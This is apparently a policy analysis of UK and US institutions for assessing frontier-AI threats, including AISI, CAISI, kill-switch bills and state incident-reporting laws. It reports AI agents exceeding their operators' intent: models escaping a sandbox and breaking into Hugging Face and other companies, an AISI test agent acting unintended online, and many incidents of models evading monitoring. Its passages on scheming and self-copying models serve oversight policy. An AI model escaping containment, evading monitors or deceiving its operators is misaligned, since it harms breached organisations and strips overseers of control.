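AISI also caused one of the summer's incidents. During one of its tests, with internet access deliberately enabled, an AI agent took actions that its operators hadn't intended. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run and strengthening its sandboxes with advice from the NCSC. This is a good response, but AISI investigated itself, much as OpenAI chose its own investigators after the Hugging Face break-in. The government would have a stronger case for independent investigation of companies if it had arranged one for its own institute.

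### Seventeen days without early access

AISI can't make a company hand over a model. This became a practical problem in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The main explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was blunter: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), so the White House's request may not have been its only reason.

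The American request has some logic. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, every extra organisation that holds it early is another place it could leak from, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own networks first. But the administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government.

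The delay was short, and nobody has shown that it let a dangerous model through. It did show that AISI needs consent from a foreign government as well as from the companies. A British law could require a developer to cooperate, but it couldn't easily overcome an American order not to.

### AISI and CAISI compared

The two institutes do similar work and began at almost the same time. On the five questions asked of every candidate, they differ most in funding and in how much attention officials give them.

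| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| What it may examine | Risks from advanced AI, including crime and loss of control | Risks to national security, with more weight on foreign models |
| What it can find out | Company models by consent; close ties to the NCSC and GCHQ | Company models by consent; no intelligence agency in its department |
| Who must heed it | Nobody by law; ministers cite its results | Nobody by law; officials gave its findings little weight in June |
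| Money and staff | Almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, part of it a loan |
| How easily it could close | No founding statute; the prime minister moved it by announcement | No founding statute; H.R. 9363 would provide one for five years |

Transformer found that AISI appears to have more influence across government, because it contributes to regulation and works with agencies such as the NCSC. Money explains some of this, since a larger staff can test more models and find more faults, which gives officials and developers a reason to listen. But money can't be the whole explanation, because a large budget didn't give the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office much authority over other parts of its department.

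Staff continuity is harder to judge. CAISI lost two directors within four months. AISI has had no turnover as public as that, and it has survived a change of governing party and a second change of prime minister. However, its director was interim at the time of Transformer's article, and the institute has just changed departments. Britain's advantage may come less from who runs the institute than from the fact that no minister has treated its staff's former employers as a reason to remove them.

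AISI's ties to the prime minister seem more important. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, so she could take a worrying result to Downing Street without going through several departments. CAISI's director had no comparable route to Trump. Burnham's reorganisation also provides for an adviser, but the announcement named nobody, and it is unclear whether Leung still has the role. If AISI's influence depends on one person's second job, it could disappear as quickly as Scott Bessent's would if he left the Treasury.

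Britain's parliamentary system also helps it act quickly. A prime minister can move an institute without asking the legislature, and a government with a majority can usually pass its bills. The amendment appeared a week after ministers announced that they were considering one, while H.R. 9363 has waited since June for a vote by the full House. The drawback is that DSIT disappeared just as quickly, whereas a US president would have needed Congress's agreement to abolish a department.

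Another reason may be that Britain has no major developer of general-purpose models, so a critical finding doesn't threaten a national champion. The technology executives who spoke to Trump before he called off his AI order have less at stake in a British decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly suggest that AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. But being outside those countries also limits what AISI can achieve by persuading British ministers, since the decisions to withdraw Fable and delay GPT-5.6 came from Washington.

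### Parliament's criticisms and the cyber bill

The most detailed criticism comes from *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. The committee praised AISI but identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The government has no statutory right to examine models and no power to restrict or halt a deployment, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The committee also found insufficient controls on models that companies train and use internally. It wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

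The committee wants targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It is also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, propose that AISI rely less on early access. They suggest researching ways to verify developers' claims about their systems and helping British firms become trusted testers. This would make the institute more useful when it can't get early access, but it wouldn't replace that access, because outside experts can't warn ministers about an unreleased model they have never seen.

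The government's main response so far is the amendment of 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for refusal. The amendment applies to these companies through their customers, so a developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill if a power company or data centre relies on its model.

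Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. That partly answers the objection, although Parliament usually examines regulations less closely than bills. Smith also worries that developers will keep models out of Britain. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The British figure is fairly low, but even a short delay could hurt if defenders need the newest model to find flaws before attackers do.

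A power that works through customers may also miss the cases that worried Parliament. No British hospital or utility would have depended on the unreleased OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The amendment might reach such a prototype if the developer's other products brought the whole company under the bill, but that depends on the regulations. Narayan's own account of the summer suggests that developers are the place to act. He told Parliament that the organisations the models broke into had met their countries' cyber security standards, and that proper controls and monitoring around the agents would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

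Responsibility during an emergency is also unsettled. Suppose an AI agent disrupted a hospital network and a water company on the same night. The health and environment departments would each handle their own sector, the NCSC would investigate the intrusions, AISI would try to explain the agent's behaviour, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the response. None of them has a clear power to shut down the model. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that such an incident could spread faster and further than those governments are used to, and the NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond. The Defence Investment Plan commits £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

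*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Such powers could work against a model running in a British data centre, but ministers would still have to ask the company or the US government to turn off a model running on servers in the United States.

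## Proposals for an office to assess AI threats across government

The British government expects a named department to estimate how likely each listed risk is and how much harm it would do. Since 2023, American think tanks, senators and AI companies have proposed ways to get similar estimates for AI risks, usually by creating an office or giving an existing one much broader duties. Most also wanted the office to test models, license them or keep dangerous ones off the market.

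### Designs from 2023 to 2025

*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a short 2023 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology and national security think tank, compares where the government could house oversight of the AI uses that matter most. A standalone agency would collect expertise in one place and catch problems that fall between departments, but it would be slow and expensive to build. An office inside an existing department could use that department's staff and legal powers, though it might consider AI only as it relates to the department's mission. A White House unit would be neutral among departments, but it couldn't regulate anyone. The Treasury's response to Mythos supports the concern that an office inside a department would view AI too narrowly.

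Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed a much larger structure in *Defense in Depth*. They wrote the plan for the State Department on behalf of their company, Gladstone AI, after consulting more than 200 people over thirteen months. At first, an AI Observatory would keep the government informed about developments in AI, while an interagency task force oversaw temporary safeguards. Agencies would agree on the warning signs of an AI incident and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. Later, Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license the development and deployment of models.

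The observatory and the warning signs don't depend on licensing, and they are more relevant to threat assessment than the regulator, which received most of the attention. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey two years later, practitioners still disagreed about whether anyone would foresee a loss of control, and even a poor list of agreed warning signs would have given them something to correct.

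In December 2024 five senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, proposed a narrower body that could block the release of an AI model. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. Eight agencies, including CISA and NSA, would each have lent the office at least one person for a year or more. The bill authorised $50 million.

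The office would first have set a baseline for how far someone could get towards a CBRN or cyber threat without a frontier model, then designed a test to measure how much a model added. Developers would have run the test before releasing a model and sent the results to the office, which could have taken up to 90 days to review them. If the office found the safeguards inadequate, it could have prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly defied the ban would have faced up to ten years in prison.

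The baseline is a sensible idea, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. The bill's scope was weaker. It barred the office from requiring tests for risks other than CBRN and cyber, so loss of control could have appeared only in a study of new risks, due every two years. The bill also covered only models that people in the United States could use, which would probably have excluded OpenAI's internal prototype. Romney introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

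The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department instead. Under their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to join a classified testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The duty starts when a developer takes steps towards a training run, so it could apply long before a model is released. The tests would cover weaponisation by an adversary, threats to infrastructure, loss of control and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate a system. The energy secretary would recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress within 360 days and update the plan every year. The plan would have to address automated AI development, one of the threats that no agency owns.

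An October 2025 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted Dean Ball as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill is milder than that, because a developer would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model but wouldn't have to pass. Ball's worry still has some basis, since the department could hold up a release by asking for more material, and fines would start at $1 million a day. A less noticed problem is that the bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers". Chatbots do this all the time, so trivial cases could overwhelm the programme.

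The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* deals most directly with threats that no agency owns. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities to a clearinghouse, which would sort the reports and pass each one to the lead agency for that kind of threat. For example, if a company found that its model could break into computer systems unaided, the report would go to CISA, which would check the finding and arrange for utilities to use the same model to find flaws in their own systems. For a threat that no agency covers, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would act as interim lead until the government found a better one. The most severe cases would go to the president and the National Security Council.

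The interim lead is a simple remedy that would cost almost nothing. The case for the proposed clearinghouse has weakened, though. The Federation picked the Commerce Department's export control bureau because it already received companies' reports under Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce then used its export powers against Anthropic in June 2026, so developers would now hesitate to send the bureau their worst results.

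### Proposals after the 2026 break-ins

Lawmakers introduced many bills in response to the summer's incidents, most of them about reporting or emergency powers. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would create a framework for testing models before deployment but leave incident reports voluntary. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokers must join and that polices them under government supervision.

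Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the DNI, order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also require companies to report incidents and to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their own models.

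By September, the most likely legislative vehicle was a draft bill from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to sources, nothing else could pass before 2027. Cruz said the draft dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, which suggests a narrower scope than loss of control. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency and certification of new models. ControlAI, a campaign group, had earlier proposed making the AI Safety Institute an independent regulator outside its department. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety in November.

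OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, seven weeks before it disclosed the break-in. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before every major release, on a fixed timetable. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline.

| Design | Host | Threats covered | Access to company information | Power to compel | Status |
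|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP, 2023 | New agency, existing department or White House unit | High-consequence uses of AI | Companies submit tools for review | Depends on the host | Options memo |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | New regulator, preceded by an observatory and task force | Weaponisation; loss of control | Monitoring at first, then licensing | Rules and licences | Not adopted |
| Romney bill, 2024 | Commerce | CBRN; cyber | Test results and further material before release | Could prohibit a release | Lapsed |
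| Federation's early warning system | Export control bureau, with a lead agency per threat | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; loss of control; anything left over | Mandatory reports on dangerous capabilities | Over reporting only | Not adopted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy | Weaponisation; infrastructure; loss of control; scheming; civil liberties and jobs | Code, data and weights on request | No release without taking part; daily fines | Introduced; not law as of February 2026 |
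| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Homeland Security | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Incident reports | Could order a shutdown | Introduced in July |
| OpenAI's plan, 2026 | CAISI | CBRN; cyber; loss of control; AI that speeds up AI development | Evaluation before release; periodic outside assessments | Over evaluation, not release | Company proposal |

The proposals that cover the widest range of threats are mostly the furthest from becoming law. Congress has agreed more easily on weapons and hacking, where an agency already has expertise.

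### The Energy Department as host

The Energy Department is better suited than any other department to run classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists listed it as an alternative host because its laboratories have classified facilities for testing models and work alongside the people who would respond to a nuclear threat. The department also has an intelligence office, which Commerce lacks, so its analysts can compare test results with intelligence on foreign weapons programmes.

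The Energy Department's computing power strengthens the claim. The America First Policy Institute gives an example of how little computing power the rest of the government has for classified AI. In 2025 the military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips for its classified work, and its chief data officer said nobody else in the Defense Department seemed to have as much. The Energy Department is working with Nvidia and Oracle to build a data centre called Solstice, with about 100,000 such chips. It isn't clear that Solstice will handle secret material, but a department that can build it could probably build a secure one too.

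Support for using the laboratories is bipartisan. In October the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds asked the administration to ensure that both CAISI and the laboratories could test models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. They also wanted qualified private testers to add to that capacity.

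The department also has a conflict of interest. An earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, called for it to play "a leading role" in making the most of AI. The department now runs the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science and has more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies. An office that found a leading model dangerous might be criticising a system its own department relies on. One of the department's predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

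The Energy Department's expertise is also uneven. A weapons laboratory can judge whether a model would help someone design a bomb or a pathogen, but it has no obvious advantage over CAISI in explaining why a model attacked a company without being told to. The department seems well suited to CBRN evaluation but may not be the right place to assess every AI threat.

### What a broad mandate would contain

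An office that assessed threats but didn't license or ban models could be small. It would still need five things set out in law, and existing proposals include most of them.

1. A standing list of threats. The list would name each threat, its owner, the signs that it was getting worse and a rough estimate of how likely it was and how soon. It could begin with the six threats in the table at the start and add others as they appeared. The Romney bill's study every two years would be far too slow. The America First Policy Institute suggests a quarterly report on international competition in AI, and the same interval would suit a list of threats.

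2. A right to obtain information. From agencies, the office would need test results and relevant intelligence, as NCTC has for terrorism. From developers, it would need incident logs, evaluation results and an account of what their unreleased models can do. Hawley and Blumenthal would go further and let the government take copies of the weights. That seems unnecessary for assessment, and every extra copy is something a spy could steal. Analysts could examine a model on the company's premises. The Federation also recommends protecting reports from public records requests, which would make companies more candid.

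3. Power to ask that an owner be named. The office shouldn't assign work to cabinet departments itself, since they would fight it. It could instead put a written request to the president's staff, and CAISI or another interim lead would hold the threat until they decided.

4. A deadline for agencies to answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to do anything, but the transportation secretary has to reply to each of its recommendations within 90 days. For AI, 30 days would be more reasonable, with a few days for emergencies. An agency could refuse a recommendation if it gave its reasons.

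5. Reports to Congress. These would go to the intelligence and homeland security committees as well as the science and commerce ones, with a classified annex and a public version. The public version should list every threat without an owner and every request that an agency had left unanswered. Embarrassment would be the office's main sanction, so the list matters more than the prose around it.

Of the five, only the right to company information clearly needs a new law. A president could order the rest immediately, but a successor could cancel them as quickly.

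### Incident reports under state law

States have moved first on incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will also bring in reports at state level.

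The first evidence of a loss of control could go to an emergency management office in California or a financial regulator in New York, neither of which is an obvious place to send it. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the federal government but doesn't require them to. It also counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no physical harm to anyone, so it may not have qualified. OpenAI would base a federal reporting duty on the state laws and apply it to incidents involving "deployed models", which might miss incidents involving an unreleased prototype.

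*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a new California law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models by 2028. A federal assessment office could use the information produced under state laws if the states agreed to share it. But *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. If such a law removed the state duties without replacing them, the government would know less than it does now.

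### The 2026 break-ins with such an office in place

If an office with these powers had existed before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it would have had loss of control on its list of threats and a right to ask about unreleased models. An analyst might have learned that OpenAI was testing the attack skills of models it had made more willing to attack, and might have asked about the sandbox's only connection to the outside. This scenario is optimistic, since people at OpenAI who knew the system far better evidently didn't expect the models to escape through that connection.

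The office would have made no difference during the break-in, because a duty to report doesn't help until the company notices something. Only better monitoring inside the company would have detected the break-in sooner.

According to Lau and colleagues, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. During those five days, the office could have required every large developer to say whether its agents had been running tests with any route to the internet. The answers might have identified OpenAI sooner, and might also have uncovered the break-ins at the other companies, which came out over the following weeks.

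After that, the office could have compared the four companies' records by giving them all the same search instructions and inspecting a sample of the results. This might have caught what Anthropic's first search missed. By October, Cantwell and Rounds wrote, companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or done something else unexpected. Most of these are probably minor, but someone has to identify the serious ones, and a government that sees only what companies choose to publish can't tell whether those are becoming more common.

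The office could then have written the missing assessment. NSA would have judged how difficult the attacks were, CAISI would have tested how often the models behaved this way, and CISA would have described what a similar model might reach in a power company or hospital. The president could have had one estimate of the danger by August. In September, Senator Hawley was still trying to find out what had happened and sent OpenAI 16 questions. The office would close this gap more completely than any other, because an assessment requires only information and people to analyse it.

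The office would also have asked for an agency to be made responsible for loss of control. The White House might have chosen CAISI, which would then have had to say within a month what it planned to do. A deadline could also have led the agencies to issue their joint guidance on sandboxes sooner, though good technical advice takes time.

If the office had recommended stopping such tests until the companies fixed their sandboxes, no agency could have ordered a halt. Commerce's export powers cover foreigners' access to technology, not a company's experiments on its own computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap. But Homeland Security would have to recognise the danger in time, and the department has recently broken up its weapons office and lost much of CISA's staff. A shutdown order also wouldn't help much if the model had copied itself to machines its developer didn't control.

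### Objections to a new office

An AI developer may already deal with CAISI, NSA, the Treasury, CISA, the Super Intelligence Force and several state offices, and SCSP warned that a new agency would take time and money to set up. A new office would add to the paperwork if it only required another form, but would reduce it if it gave companies a single place to report and passed the reports on. The Federation estimated that its clearinghouse would cost $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports. Proper assessment would cost more, but the sum is small compared with the budget of the old Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office.

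That office is also the best example of responsibility without power, and an AI office would have the same problem if Congress gave it a title but no powers. Supporters of an AI office can reply that assessment needs less power than coordination does. The transport safety board has influence because it can get evidence and the department has to reply to it. If Congress removed those two powers from the bill during negotiations, it would be better not to create the office.

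A joint assessment may also mislead everyone at once. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and they were wrong. The same could happen with AI, where the evidence is thin and experts disagree about basic points. Printing dissents is a partial remedy. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the 2002 judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme, and its dissent appeared in the text. The office should print dissents prominently, and other agencies should keep the right to write their own assessments, as they do under the law on NCTC. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody outside NSA can catch its mistakes, so the present arrangement is also open to this kind of error.

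Secrecy makes errors harder to find. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right have asked the White House to publish its framework for testing models, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it. An assessment office might become just as closed, since much of its material would be classified or commercially sensitive. But the British risk register shows that a government can publish its list of risks, its method and rough likelihoods while withholding the details. Congress would have to require this disclosure in the statute creating the office, since officials seldom volunteer it.

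The risk of capture by industry is harder to address. The office would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a handful of companies or hope to. SCSP compared four ways to staff such a body. Rotating fellows and outside contractors would bring fresh knowledge but have conflicts of interest, and companies might hesitate to show their secrets to a competitor's future employee. Permanent staff would be more independent but expensive. A federally funded research centre falls between the two. The best arrangement is probably a permanent core that writes the assessments, with borrowed specialists who advise on particular models but not on their former employers' work. Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also make recruitment harder. The America First Policy Institute notes that experts already hesitate to join the government because they would have to sell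 most of their shares in technology companies.

Political pressure could damage a new office more than industry pressure. The office would face the same people who removed CAISI's director and stopped it publishing evaluations. A fixed term for its head, Senate confirmation and a legal duty to send the same assessment to Congress and the president would make interference more visible, but wouldn't prevent it, because a president can leave the post empty or ignore the reports. These safeguards are worth having mainly because quietly changing an assessment is riskier when congressional committees have the earlier version.

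Critics' concern about losing sector knowledge is a good argument against a large regulator but a weaker one against an office that only assesses threats. The people who know how a hospital or a power grid works are in the departments that deal with them, and SCSP feared that a central agency would take decisions away from those departments. Under the Federation's scheme, the lead agencies would do the work in their own subjects, much as sector agencies now protect critical infrastructure. The office would need to borrow their experts, and it should leave the response to the agencies.

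### Strengthening the agencies that exist

Many people who see the same gaps would rather fix existing agencies than create a new one. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and funding it properly. Under its plan, a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate the departments and report regularly to Congress. CISA would include AI companies in its incident response plans, and officials would rehearse with the companies and review each incident. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to a cabinet member and would give CAISI new duties only as its staff became able to carry them out. Cantwell and Rounds also put funding CAISI ahead of creating any new body.

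The best argument against a new office is the shortage of people. The America First Policy Institute counts only 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISI and calls it the government's densest concentration of AI talent. A new office would recruit from the same small group and might badly weaken the team that produces its evidence. The Institute proposes spending $50–100 million a year on CAISI instead. Even excellent assessments from a new office would also not fix CISA's shortage of staff or CAISI's lack of access.

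Existing bodies also already have agreements, clearances and buildings that a new office would need. CAISI has agreements with the main developers, and the laboratories and NSA have clearances and secure buildings. The merger that created Homeland Security's weapons office gives little reason to expect another reorganisation to go smoothly. Congress offered CAISI $20 million and might not fund a new office any better.

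The case is weaker for threats that don't resemble any agency's usual work. The America First Policy Institute, which favours strengthening CAISI, concedes that AI "does not fit neatly" into most agencies' missions. Its example is distillation by Chinese companies. The intelligence agencies may monitor and disrupt the people doing it, but they have little contact with the American companies it harms and no strong motive to help them. More money wouldn't change what those agencies regard as their job. The Institute proposes that CAISI act as a "front door" for industry and coordinate the rest.

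CNAS's plan would provide most of the functions of an assessment office without creating one, through a lead agency, an interagency working group, and reports to Congress. The main differences are that the working group's leaders would have other full-time jobs and that companies could still decline to share information. CNAS expected that voluntary sharing would probably become insufficient and wanted officials to prepare a plan for making it compulsory. It published that advice eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and developers still have no general federal duty to report such incidents.
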